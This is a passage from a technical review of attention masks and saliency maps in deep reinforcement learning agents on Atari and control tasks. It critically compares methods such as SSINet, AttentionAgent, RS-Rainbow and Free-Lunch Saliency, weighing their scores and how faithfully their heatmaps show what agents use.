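and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Suppose the ball in Breakout is on the left in the source and on the right in the target. The side walls look the same in both frames, so their mask values can be 0, and the source supplies them. On the right, the target's mask has to be close to 1, or the rebuilt frame would have no ball. On the left, the source's mask has to be close to 1 to erase the old ball. That leaves no features there at all, and the decoder has to fill in the plain background by itself.

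A mask of 1 everywhere would rebuild the target perfectly and be useless. The loss therefore charges for every bright location:

L = ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖²* + ‖x̃ₜ − xₜ‖² + λ‖Ψ(xₜ)‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt frame x̂ₜ. The asterisk means that this term ignores pixels with a squared error below a threshold, so small changes in the background don't count. The second term is the error of an ordinary autoencoder, which rebuilds the target from its own features and keeps those features meaningful. The last term is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the mask values.

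The agent multiplies the feature map of its own convolutional network by this mask, with no residual path. The mask is soft and acts on features instead of pixels, so the policy still receives a weakened version of the background and may be able to use it.

Wu and colleagues added the mask to A2C, an actor-critic method, and trained agents on six Atari games with five runs each. The agents with masks learned faster and scored higher than those without, and the same happened in four games with a different training algorithm. The learning curves stop at 10 million steps, a quarter of the training that Manchin and colleagues gave their agents, so they are better evidence of faster early learning than of higher final scores.

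The researchers also trained a single mask network on frames from Asteroids, Assault and Ms. Pacman, collected by an agent that pressed buttons at random. They then froze the network and used it while separate agents learned the three games. These agents did nearly as well as agents whose mask networks were trained on only one game. A mask network trained on Assault also helped an agent learn Carnival, a game it had not been trained on.

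In another comparison, reward alone trained the mask, through the same multiplication. Across four games, agents with these masks did sometimes better and sometimes worse than agents with no mask, and the self-supervised masks beat both. (Wu and colleagues call the reward-trained mask "top-down" because the goal shapes it. It still depends only on the picture, unlike the queries of Mott and colleagues' agent, which come from memory.)

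The masks that helped most are less convincing as descriptions of the agent, so anyone who wants both a good agent and an explanation of it faces a trade-off. The shared mask was complete before any of the three agents had learned anything, so, like Liu and colleagues' optical-flow mask, it describes the scene rather than the agent. It was fairly good at locating objects. When the researchers used its brightest points to guess where the objects in Ms. Pacman were, they found 72% of the objects, and 52% of the guesses were right. Transporter, an earlier method that marks a fixed number of points on each frame, found 33% of the objects, and 23% of its guesses were right.

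### What moves and what is hard to predict

*Unsupervised Visual Attention and Invariance for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Lian and Yu, 2021) builds on Transporter to help agents cope with unfamiliar backgrounds. Its method, VAI, has three stages. First, a network learns to place a set of keypoints on each frame, with almost the same equation as above, except that the mask consists of round blobs around the keypoints. The blobs are imprecise, so a decoder turns them into a fuller outline of the foreground. The decoder also produces traces of the background from its own parameters. VAI removes these by subtracting the decoder's output for an all-zero input, then rounds each pixel of the mask to 0 or 1.

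Wang and colleagues call the subtraction causal inference. It isolates the effect of the input on the decoder, but it doesn't involve the policy, so it doesn't show what causes the agent's actions.

In the last stage, another network, the adapter, learns to recover the clean mask from pictures with altered colours, added boxes, noise and darkened copies of the foreground. Only the adapter is used afterwards. The policy receives the frame multiplied by the adapter's mask, so background pixels should be black.

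Training the mask takes 5,000 steps of random behaviour and no reward, but it requires everything that matters to the task to move. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, the target stays still throughout each episode. The researchers drew half of the frame pairs from different episodes so that the target would change position between them. They describe the method as task-agnostic, but this choice depended on knowing that the target mattered.

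VAI outperformed two other methods on backgrounds that the agents had not seen in training. When colours were changed at random, its average score over nine simulated control tasks was 793. The same learning algorithm without VAI averaged 467, and an earlier method that keeps adjusting its vision network while in use averaged 531. With VAI, a robot arm trained to close a drawer on a grid-patterned surface succeeded 82% of the time across seven surfaces, compared with 25% for each of the other two methods.

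The masking alone did not produce this robustness. Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time for the task of opening a drawer, with these success rates:

| Components | Grid (training) | Wood | Metal | Fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 98% | 18% | 35% | 2% |
| + varied images while learning to act | 100% | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| + mask | 100% | 18% | 13% | 38% |
| + varied images while learning the mask | 100% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

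A mask network trained only on clean images did not improve results on wood and worsened them on metal. Discarding the background helps only if the mask network can still recognise the background when it changes.

On marble, even the full system opened the drawer only 43% of the time. The masks show that the adapter classified parts of the gripper and the drawer handle as background, probably because light reflecting off the gripper was about as white as the marble. The policy acts on the masked image, so any part of the handle missing from the mask is also missing from the policy's input. A few photographs of a new surface are enough to check for this problem without running the robot.

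Keeping only the keypoints discards too much. In a walking task, an agent that received the coordinates of 24 keypoints scored 709, compared with 889 for VAI and 935 for an agent given the true joint positions. The keypoint network didn't consistently distinguish the left foot from the right.

Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, keep patches that are hard to predict. They start from a masked autoencoder, a Transformer that sees a random quarter of an image's patches and learns to rebuild the rest. Theirs divides each Atari frame into 144 patches and trains on frames from random play. It then rebuilds every patch from only the patches around it and measures the error:

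E(i, j) = (1/p²) ‖X(i, j) − Y(i, j)‖²

where X is the real patch, Y the rebuilt one and p the width of a patch in pixels. Plain water in Seaquest is easy to rebuild from more water, but a fish is not, so the fish has a large error.

The number of patches kept varies from frame to frame. The program ranks the patches by error and keeps them from the largest error down, stopping roughly where the next one would add less than an average share of the total. The policy receives an encoded version of each patch it keeps. The encoder is a Transformer, so each encoding can also contain information from other patches that went through it.

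These are average scores after 100,000 steps, a very short training run. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN. In the last column, it also started with the random-play data that the autoencoder had used.

| Game | Selected patches | All patches | Rainbow | Rainbow + random-play data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 670 | 406 | 341 | 484 |
| Ms. Pacman | 904 | 760 | 1,015 | 985 |
| Seaquest | 558 | 538 | 396 | 463 |
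| Battle Zone | 11,980 | 10,628 | 10,602 | 13,992 |

Selecting patches scored higher than using all of them in every game, though only slightly in Seaquest, and in Frostbite the standard deviation (732) was larger than the mean. The comparison with Rainbow also favors the method more than it appears to, because Jiang and Weng tried three limits on how many patches the agent could keep, and the first column reports the best of the three for each game. In Seaquest the other two limits gave 372 and 465, about the same as Rainbow. The best limit there let the agent keep 80% of the patches, which is a weak restriction.

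The weak results show that the program selects what changes on the screen, which may not be what matters in the game. In Battle Zone, it keeps the mountains on the horizon because they move, although they are irrelevant. In Ms. Pacman, it tends to treat the corridors and pellets as background because a random player leaves most of them unchanged. Jiang and Weng think that losing them explains the low score.

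Their agent has a second map, from an attention layer that combines the selected patches and is trained by reward. In Seaquest, this layer concentrated on the submarine, the oxygen bar and the enemies. Of the two maps, this one is more likely to be evidence of what the agent uses.

### A mask that preserves behaviour

The Self-Supervised Interpretable Network, or SSINet, comes from Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*. It begins with a finished agent, which they call the expert. They freeze the expert's policy π and collect 50,000 frames with the actions it chose. A new network f then learns to produce a mask for each frame s, with the loss

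L = Σ ½ ‖π(f(s) ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖f(s)‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value. The first term is small if the expert acts on the masked frame as it would on the full one. The second is a sparsity penalty, as in Wu and colleagues' method. The expert itself supplies the training signal, so this mask has a much better claim to be about a particular agent than one learned by rebuilding frames.

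Shi and colleagues tested it in some Atari games and in Duckietown, a driving simulator in which a small car has to stay in its lane. They first ran the expert on full and masked frames, and it took almost the same actions on both. In Duckietown, the masks kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the middle.

They then compared the expert's returns with masked and full frames on ten Duckietown maps, with 15 episodes on each. The expert had trained on only one of the maps. Its returns were higher with masked frames on nine of the ten. This complicates using the mask as an explanation, because returns would have been about the same if the mask had left every action unchanged. On unfamiliar maps, the mask apparently removed scenery that had been misleading the expert, so it left out something that affected the expert's behaviour.

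A further test measured how much useful information the masks keep. New agents learned from scratch using only the pixels inside the masks. In Enduro they averaged 2,755 points with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with masks from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method and 820 with masks based on gradients. The order was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. Shi and colleagues give no scores for full frames in this test. They also don't say whether the three kinds of mask covered equal areas, so part of SSINet's advantage may come from keeping more of the screen.

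The size of the bright region depends on α. As α increases, the masks in Duckietown shrink towards the inner edges of the lines and the parts nearest the car. Shi and colleagues use this shrinkage to rank features by importance, which seems sensible, but the dependence on α also means that a map for one value has no natural boundary between what matters and what doesn't.

They also use the masks to explain failures. At a corner beside a lake, the mask moved from the white line to the water and grass, and the car got stuck. They call this "attention shift" and attribute it to the agent. However, the mask network may have been what failed, because it was trained on the expert's driving and the corner was unlike anything on the expert's training map. Changing the lake's colour and running the expert without a mask would show whether the lake affected its steering.

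A similar problem affects their measurements of how attention influences performance. They marked the two road lines by hand, then multiplied the share of the lines that a mask kept by the share of the background that it removed. This product correlated well with return, with R² between 0.50 and 0.76 on four maps. But all the masks belonged to the same expert and differed only in α. The correlation therefore shows that this expert drives better with a better mask, but little about why one expert drives better than another.

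### Sufficient and necessary regions

SSINet's loss asks whether a region is sufficient. If m is a mask that keeps the region, the region is sufficient for an action when

π(m ⊙ s) ≈ π(s)

It is necessary when removing it, and leaving everything else, changes the action:

π((1 − m) ⊙ s) ≠ π(s)

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from either. Suppose an agent adds one point if the ball is high and another if the opponent's paddle is high, and moves up if the total is at least one. When both are high, either one alone is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A mask trained with a sparsity penalty would tend to keep only the ball, because it is smaller, even though the agent uses both. If the agent needed two points to move up, both objects would be necessary and neither alone would be sufficient.

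So the dark part of an SSINet mask may contain things the agent uses, if the bright part carries the same information. Testing whether the agent needs the bright part would mean blacking it out, much as Itaya and colleagues did by inverting their masks.

Blacking out part of an image has no effect on features that are already black. In Tennis, an important feature was black, so Shi and colleagues had to brighten every pixel slightly before their method would work. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, use a better replacement. While training a mask to predict a player's actions, they fill the hidden area with features from a random other frame, so the prediction network has to handle misleading content instead of a blank.

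A region can also be sufficient for learning a task without being what an existing agent relies on. Krauss and Yairi trained new agents through masks whose values averaged 16%. Their score relative to agents with a full view was 1.10, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.238). They scored significantly higher than agents with inverted masks. This is good evidence that the masks keep most of what a player needs, but agents with a full view may still use the rest of the image.

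*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with masks that the agent doesn't have to learn. An object detector finds the objects in an Atari frame, and the program hides everything else, including the maze in Ms. Pacman. In that game, agents trained on the masked frames scored between 4,549 and 7,188, depending on how the mask represented the objects, compared with 3,174 for an agent trained on ordinary frames. The missing maze is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the low score of Jiang and Weng's agent in Ms. Pacman. The missing pellets could matter more, or 100,000 steps may be too few to learn a maze that the agent can't see.

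An agent that plays well without seeing part of the image may do poorly when the game changes. In Riverraid, where a plane flies along a river, agents that couldn't see the river scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the 7,849 of an agent that could. When the researchers straightened the river, the agent that could see it still scored 6,689, but the others fell to between 2,705 and 2,932, perhaps because they had learned where the banks usually were.

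Knowing what a policy receives also doesn't show which parts it uses. All of Blüml and colleagues' Pong agents won 21–0 in the normal game. When the researchers made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving away from it, an agent that received object masks still averaged a lead of 20 points, but one that received a list of the objects' properties lost every point. Both had access to the ball and the opponent, but the second evidently depended on the opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a 2025 comparison of agents with object-based inputs, likewise reports that these inputs protect mainly against visual changes and that shortcuts remain when the rules of the game change.

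### Patches that vote

AttentionAgent, which Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, presented, has a much tighter limit on what the policy receives. It shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7. With three colours, each patch consists of 147 numbers. Two small matrices turn these into a key and a query of four numbers each, and the patches then vote:

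A = softmax((XWₖ)(XW_q)ᵀ / √147)

vⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

Each row of X represents one patch. Row i of A contains the attention weights from patch i to every patch, including itself, and these weights sum to 1. Adding up column j gives vⱼ, the total weight patch j receives. The agent keeps the ten patches with the highest totals.

AttentionAgent discards the contents of the patches, which ordinary self-attention would combine using the weights. Its controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives only the coordinates of the ten patch centres, which is 20 numbers per frame. The whole agent has 3,667 adjustable parameters, compared with 445,955 for a standard agent trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

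Picking the top ten is an abrupt step that gradients can't pass through, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary method. It tests 256 versions of the agent at a time and moves towards those that score best. The method therefore uses reward to train the selection and the controller together.

They tested the agent on CarRacing, where a car seen from above follows a winding track, and on DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs. They then changed each game's appearance without retraining the agent. The world model in this table is an agent that first learns to compress and predict frames.

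| Scene | AttentionAgent | World model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, unchanged | 914 | 901 | 865 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 | 505 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 | 615 |
| Red blob near the car | 898 | 446 | 855 |
| DoomTakeCover, unchanged | 1,125 | 959 | – |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 | – |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 | – |
| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 | – |

Scores above 900 in CarRacing and 750 in DoomTakeCover count as solving the task. AttentionAgent scored above or close to these thresholds throughout. The blob test is weak evidence for the value of attention, because the blob barely lowered the PPO agent's score either.

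The agent failed when the changes were larger. When Tang and colleagues drew a fake second lane beside the track, the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video, the agent selected patches on a cat's white belly and the car stopped. They acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based methods, because none altered the objects that mattered.

In the unchanged games, the selected patches make intuitive sense. In the driving game, they lie along the edge of the road and move to a bend before the car turns. In Doom, they cover fireballs and monsters. But the controller receives only the positions of the patches, so a fireball and a piece of wall at the same position would give it the same input, except for any information carried by the patches' ranking. Some patches also covered the portrait of the player's character at the bottom of the Doom screen. Tang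 and colleagues suspect that these serve as fixed points for judging the distance to the fireballs, a use that would be hard to guess from what the patches show.

A successor, *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), replaces the squares with rough object-like regions and gives the agent more information about each one.

### Information in the choice itself

The ten positions are everything the controller learns from the current frame, which is a stronger guarantee than any soft bottleneck offers. But the other 519 patches are not irrelevant, because they also vote. Take three patches, of which the agent keeps one:

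| Voter | For A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agent keeps A. Suppose C changes colour and its votes become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, while the other rows stay the same. The totals are then 1.0, 1.7 and 0.3, and the agent keeps B. The change in C altered what the controller received, even though the map never highlights C.

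Tang and colleagues replaced the grass in CarRacing with random pixels and trained new agents there. An agent that selected ten patches averaged 577 points, a mediocre score but enough to get round the track. All of its selected patches lay on the noise rather than the road. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020), a later account, suggests that the agent estimated where the lane was from the number of patches on each side of the screen. Tang and Ha don't test this, but it fits the design, since patches that avoid the road still reveal where it is. A viewer who assumed the white squares marked what mattered to the agent would wrongly conclude that the road did not matter.

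Researchers have studied the same effect in classifiers where one network selects parts of the input and a second makes a prediction from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, if the input fully determines the class and has at least as many features as there are classes, the first network can reveal the class by keeping at most one feature. With handwritten digits, for example, it could keep the first pixel for a 0, the second for a 1 and so on, and the second network would need only the pixel's position to identify the digit. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) describes a digit classifier that kept its full accuracy with a single pixel per image. The paper distinguishes label leakage, where the selection encodes the answer, from feature leakage, where it encodes the values of features that were left out.

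A selector can also convey information by leaving a feature out. *Hide&Seek* (2026) analyses a selector that behaves as intended except that it drops one feature whenever that feature's value falls within a certain range. A prediction network trained alongside it can learn that the feature's absence means its value is in that range. In Pong, a mask could hide the ball whenever it was in the upper half of the screen. The policy could then infer the ball's rough position from its absence, and hiding the ball would reduce any sparsity penalty on the mask.

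Two networks learn a code of this kind most easily when they train together on the same goal. AttentionAgent's networks train this way, and its controller receives only the selection, so all the information has to come from the choice of patches. Wu and colleagues trained their shared mask only to rebuild frames, which didn't reward it for encoding good actions, although a policy could still learn from the mask's outline. SSINet's policy was frozen and couldn't learn a code, but its mask network could still, in principle, find dark shapes that push the policy towards the right action for the wrong reason.

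One could directly measure how much AttentionAgent's discarded patches matter by repainting only pixels outside the ten selected patches and counting how often the selection, and then the action, changes. Tang and colleagues come close to this by testing the agent in altered scenes, but they report only the scores.

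## From attention weights to a heatmap on the screen

An attention module on top of the standard Atari network produces 49 weights, one for each cell of the 7 by 7 feature map. The frame has 7,056 pixels (84 by 84), so a program has to spread the weights over the pixels to display them as a heatmap. There are several ways to do this. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, reviewed earlier attention agents and found two papers that were vague about how their maps were drawn.

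### What one cell covers

The part of the image that can affect a cell is the cell's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a rule for its width that works backwards from the last layer. If r neighbouring positions in a layer's output matter, the number that matter in its input is

r′ = s · r + (k − s)

where k is the width of the filter and s is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. Starting from one cell in the standard network:

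- the third layer (k = 3, s = 1) gives 1 × 1 + 2 = 3;
- the second layer (k = 4, s = 2) gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8;
- the first layer (k = 8, s = 4) gives 4 × 8 + 4 = 36.

One cell therefore covers 36 by 36 pixels, or 18% of the frame. On the original Atari screen, that is about 69 pixels wide and 90 high. The strides multiply to 8, so each cell's window starts 8 pixels after its neighbour's, and the two windows share 28 of their 36 columns.

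Pixels near the middle of a window usually influence the cell more than those at the edge, because they can reach it by more routes through the network. In the Atari network, a pixel in the middle of the window has 16 routes to the cell through the three layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence follows a bell curve and is concentrated in a fraction of the full window.

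### Three ways to draw the same weights

The simplest method stretches the 7 by 7 grid over the frame, so that each cell covers 12 by 12 pixels. Programs often smooth the result, which turns the coarse steps between cells into gradual changes. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024), which discusses similar maps in image classifiers, warns that any gradient in such an overlay probably comes from the enlargement.

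A second method draws a 36 by 36 pixel square over each cell's receptive field, with brightness set by the cell's weight, and adds the squares together. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) recommends a version of this for image classifiers because stretching doesn't account for the size of the receptive fields.

A third method backpropagates from the attention module. It takes the gradient of one cell's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the score.

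Suppose that all the attention is on the top left cell and the ball is 30 pixels from the left edge and 30 from the top. The three methods would then give these pictures:

| Method | Bright area | Is the ball bright? |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 12 by 12 pixels, 2% of the frame | No |
| Receptive field | 36 by 36 pixels, 18% of the frame | Yes, like everything else in the square |
| Gradient | Some or all of the pixels in the same square | Only if small changes to it would alter the score |

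Someone looking at the stretched map would conclude that the agent was ignoring the ball, even though the ball is inside the only cell with any attention weight.

Projection has its own bias, towards the centre of the frame. A pixel in the corner belongs to one receptive field, while some pixels near the centre belong to 25. If all 49 weights were equal, the stretched map would be flat, but the projected map would be up to 25 times as bright in the middle as in the corners. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of receptive fields that contain it would remove this bias.

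### RS-Rainbow

The Region-Sensitive Rainbow agent, or RS-Rainbow, draws its maps with gradients. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, added an attention module to Rainbow, the improved version of DQN. The module takes the 7 by 7 feature map I and computes two score maps, using only the features at each location. A softmax (or, in three games, a sigmoid) turns the scores into weights P₁ and P₂. The agent multiplies the features by each set of weights and adds the results:

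F = P₁ ⊙ I + P₂ ⊙ I

There is no residual path, and F keeps the 7 by 7 layout, so the later layers still know where everything is.

Yang and colleagues considered stretching the weights over the frame but judged the result "highly inaccurate" because a cell's receptive field is much larger than its share of the grid. Instead, they take the highest score in each map, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, and show every pixel with a nonzero gradient. They call each picture a gaze.

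In Ms. Pacman, one gaze stayed on the player's character while the other moved between ghosts, fruit and tunnel exits. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, one gaze again followed the character. The other usually covered the next floe to jump to, and often covered the igloo when it was nearly finished. Yang and colleagues think this shows that the agent "understands" the logic of the game and relies on observing the igloo.

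That conclusion is too strong for these pictures. A gaze can't be larger than one receptive field, and showing all non-zero gradients tends to fill most of that field, so the gaze's size and shape come mainly from the network's layout. A gaze can also appear in only 49 positions. If it covers the igloo, it shows only that the agent's attention was somewhere in a large square containing the igloo and whatever is near it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gazes cover too large an area to pick out single objects. A stricter threshold would give a smaller region. For example, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) backpropagates from the best-matching cell in a similar way but keeps only the top 2% of pixels.

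The gaze also leaves out the other 48 cells. If the highest weight were 0.06 and a cell across the screen had 0.05, the picture would show only the first, and a tiny change could make the gaze jump to the second. The gradient is that of the attention score, so it shows which pixels affect where the agent attends, not which pixels affect the action.

Interpreting the two gazes as separate considerations is also doubtful. The formula above is equivalent to F = (P₁ + P₂) ⊙ I, so the later layers receive only the combined weighting, with no information about which map a weight came from.

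The table compares RS-Rainbow's scores with Rainbow's published scores and with those Yang and colleagues got when they ran Rainbow themselves.

| Game | Rainbow, published | Rainbow, rerun | RS-Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,850 | 17,657 | 26,722 |
| Breakout | 418 | 371 | 434 |
| Enduro | 2,126 | 2,284 | 2,329 |
| Frostbite | 9,591 | 11,298 | 12,902 |
| Ms. Pacman | 5,380 | 6,686 | 7,219 |
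| Pong | 20.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 15,899 | 73,601 | 245,307 |
| Space Invaders | 18,789 | 3,001 | 19,670 |

RS-Rainbow beat the rerun in seven games and tied in Pong, where the maximum score is 21. The 555% improvement in Space Invaders mostly reflects a poor rerun, since the gain over the published score is only 5%. But the published agent had trained for 200 million steps, and RS-Rainbow for 50 million (100 million in Frostbite). Each of RS-Rainbow's scores averages 600 test games, but the random seeds apparently varied only the test games, not the training, so luck in training could explain some of the smaller gaps.

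The improvement doesn't seem to carry over to other training methods. When Nikulin and colleagues trained the same module with PPO, it scored 583 in Beam Rider, compared with 6,949 for an agent without attention.

### Free-Lunch Saliency

Nikulin and colleagues designed their module, Free-Lunch Saliency (FLS), to produce attention maps without lowering the agent's performance. It has two small convolutional layers and ends with the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which turns the score at each location into a positive number. The agent multiplies the features at that location by this number. Unlike softmax weights, the numbers don't have to sum to 1, so the whole map can become brighter or darker from frame to frame. Dividing the numbers by their sum lowered the agent's average score in five of six games, by more than a third in Ms. Pacman and Seaquest.

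They built two versions. Sparse FLS adds the module to the standard network, which has 49 large receptive fields. Dense FLS replaces the convolutional layers with ones that move a single pixel at a time, which gives one cell per pixel, each with a receptive field of only 13 by 13 pixels. This produces too many features to fit in memory, so the agent sums them over all locations. Mott and colleagues' agent does the same, but it also uses a spatial basis to preserve positions, which Dense FLS lacks.

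The scores below are averages over five PPO training runs of 50 million steps each. The third column gives results for the sparse version with the same summation as the dense one.

| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Sparse FLS, summed | Dense FLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
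| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse FLS roughly matched or outperformed the agent without attention, though its large lead in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation was 13,230. Dense FLS usually did much worse. The summed version of Sparse FLS also did worse in every game, so the summation probably causes much of the drop. A spatial basis might recover some of it, but Nikulin and colleagues didn't try one.

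The maps project each attention weight onto the pixels in its receptive field. The dense maps are crisp, and in Seaquest they show attention gathering around the oxygen bar as it runs low, just before the submarine surfaces. The sparse maps are coarse, and even their large squares cover only part of the area that determines each weight. The attention module's own two layers combine neighbouring cells, so the central cell's weight depends on 68 by 68 pixels, about two thirds of the frame, but the map shows it as a square of only 36 by 36.

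The bias towards the centre is another problem for the sparse maps. Nikulin and colleagues point out that if every parameter in the attention module were zero, it would output the same number, ln 2, everywhere. When drawn this way, this uniform output would still appear as a bright area in the middle of the screen.

This matters for their measurements of map quality, which compare the maps with recordings of where human players looked. One of their metrics, normalised scanpath saliency, measures how bright the map is at the places where people looked, in standard deviations above its average. Sparse FLS had the highest value of all the models in Enduro, 1.588. But a map that is always bright in the middle can also score well if people mostly look there. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by testing whether the map is brighter where people looked in a given frame than where they looked in other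 frames. A perfect map scores 1 and chance is 0.5.

| Game | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS | RS module | Non-recurrent DARQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.530 | 0.698 | 0.654 | 0.758 |
| Enduro | 0.530 | 0.579 | 0.552 | 0.527 |
| Ms. Pacman | 0.520 | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
| Seaquest | 0.453 | 0.693 | 0.629 | 0.502 |
| Space Invaders | 0.656 | 0.419 | 0.678 | 0.679 |

The last column is a version of Sorokin and colleagues' agent without the LSTM. On this metric, Sparse FLS is close to chance in every game except Space Invaders. Its good result in Enduro therefore probably reflects a glow over the part of the screen that players usually watch, and the drawing method may have produced some of that glow. Nikulin and colleagues correctly conclude that no model is clearly the best. They also conclude that all the models beat chance, but two of these scores are well below 0.5.

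### Why masks miss their objects

Pham and Cangelosi trace the displaced masks in Mott and colleagues' agent to overlapping filters, which they argue make displacement unavoidable when a program stretches the grid over the frame. They give a formula for the error. Suppose that each cell has a window L pixels wide, that the windows start S pixels apart, and that the frame is W pixels wide. For a pixel at position l within the window of the cell in column m, the horizontal displacement is

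D = mS(1 − c) + l(1 − cS/L), where c = W / (W + S − L)

For the standard Atari network, L = 36, S = 8 and W = 84, so c = 1.5 and

D = −4m + ⅔l

A positive D means that the object is further right than the map shows. For an object in the middle of the window (l = 18), the error is 12 pixels in the first column, zero in the fourth and −12 in the seventh. Stretching therefore pushes the highlights outwards from the centre of the screen. For an object at the edge of a window, the error can reach 24 pixels, more than a quarter of the frame.

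Drawing each weight at the centre of its receptive field easily corrects the outward push without changing the agent. The object's position within the receptive field is still uncertain. Overlapping receptive fields add to this uncertainty, because one object can appear in many cells and any of them may receive the attention. Pham and Cangelosi call this the one-to-many problem.

The one-to-many problem explains the displacements in Mott and colleagues' agent better than stretching does. In Space Invaders, one head's attention appeared above the enemies and another's below them, but all the heads share one grid, so stretching would shift them in the same way. Stretching should also cause almost no horizontal error in that agent. A frame of 210 by 160 pixels gives a grid of 27 by 20 cells only if the network adds a border of blank pixels, which the formula leaves out. If the border is equally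 wide on both sides, each column of the stretched map is centred on its receptive field.

### The Interpretable Feature Extractor

Pham and Cangelosi remove the overlap. In their Interpretable Feature Extractor, the first layer's 3 by 3 filters move three pixels at a time, and the second layer's 2 by 2 filters move two positions at a time. This produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each covering its own square of 6 by 6 pixels. Because L equals S, the formula gives a displacement of zero, and the program can simply stretch the grid over the frame. Two small layers then score each cell, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the agent multiplies the features by these weights. Ordinary overlapping layers come after this step, so they can't blur the map.

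The researchers added the extractor to a fast version of Rainbow and trained it on 57 Atari games. They report clear and accurate masks in every game, but random shifts when they replaced the first layers with overlapping ones. They judged this by eye. A stronger test would have been to measure, for example, the distance from the brightest cell to the ball's true position in Pong.

Attention can still appear displaced on the map because the agent receives four frames at once and a single set of weights covers all of them, so a moving ball leaves a trail of attention. Pham and Cangelosi also used another algorithm, A3C, to train a version that sees one frame at a time, and found that its masks marked important objects too.

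Their table of scores lists medians above 890% of human level and means below 160% for every agent tested on all 57 games. This is almost certainly a labelling error. If half the games were above 890%, the mean could be below 160% only if other scores were hugely negative. *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), which introduced the underlying agent, reported a median of 205.7% on 53 games. With the two labels swapped, the results are:

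| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without attention | 139.8% | 922.4% |
| Overlapping layers with attention | 146.0% | 955.5% |
| Non-overlapping layers only | 133.5% | 896.2% |
| Full extractor | 157.2% | 944.4% |

Removing the overlap lowers performance somewhat, and the later overlapping layers seem to recover the loss. The drop may occur because the grid splits objects, so a ball that moves three pixels can produce quite different features. This explanation is more likely than Pham and Cangelosi's, a loss of parameter sharing, because a filter that moves in larger steps still uses the same parameters everywhere.

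They also report outperforming Mott and colleagues' agent on six games, with a mean of 1,970% against 1,797%. But over all 57 games, Mott and colleagues' agent scored well above the full extractor on both median (407%) and mean (1,649%). The comparison is uneven because the extractor had much less training.

The masks are also limited because each cell's score depends only on its own 6 by 6 pixels in the latest four frames. Two identical patches always get the same weight, even if one belongs to an enemy about to hit the player and the other to an enemy far away. The mask can therefore show what kinds of things the agent lets through, but not which object matters most at a given moment, unless that object looks different. Later layers have to make any further distinction, and the mask doesn't show how they do it.

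This may also explain two results that Pham and Cangelosi present as strengths. The masks were clear regardless of how well the agent played, and an agent trained on Krull still highlighted objects when run on Hero, a different game. Both results would be expected from a module that responds to small visual patterns, and they are weaker evidence that the highlighted objects influenced the agent's decisions. However, in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, agents sometimes learned to do nothing and their maps blurred, so the researchers had to run the training several times.

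Small receptive fields don't guarantee a readable map. Nikulin and colleagues moved their module to just after the first convolutional layer, where each cell covers only 8 by 8 pixels. The scores hardly changed, but the maps tended to be less coherent than those of ordinary Sparse FLS. Their layer still had overlapping filters, and they used softplus, whereas Pham and Cangelosi used softmax. Training Pham and Cangelosi's extractor with softplus and Nikulin and colleagues' early module with softmax would help show how much of the clarity comes from removing the overlap.

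## The argument over whether attention weights explain a decision

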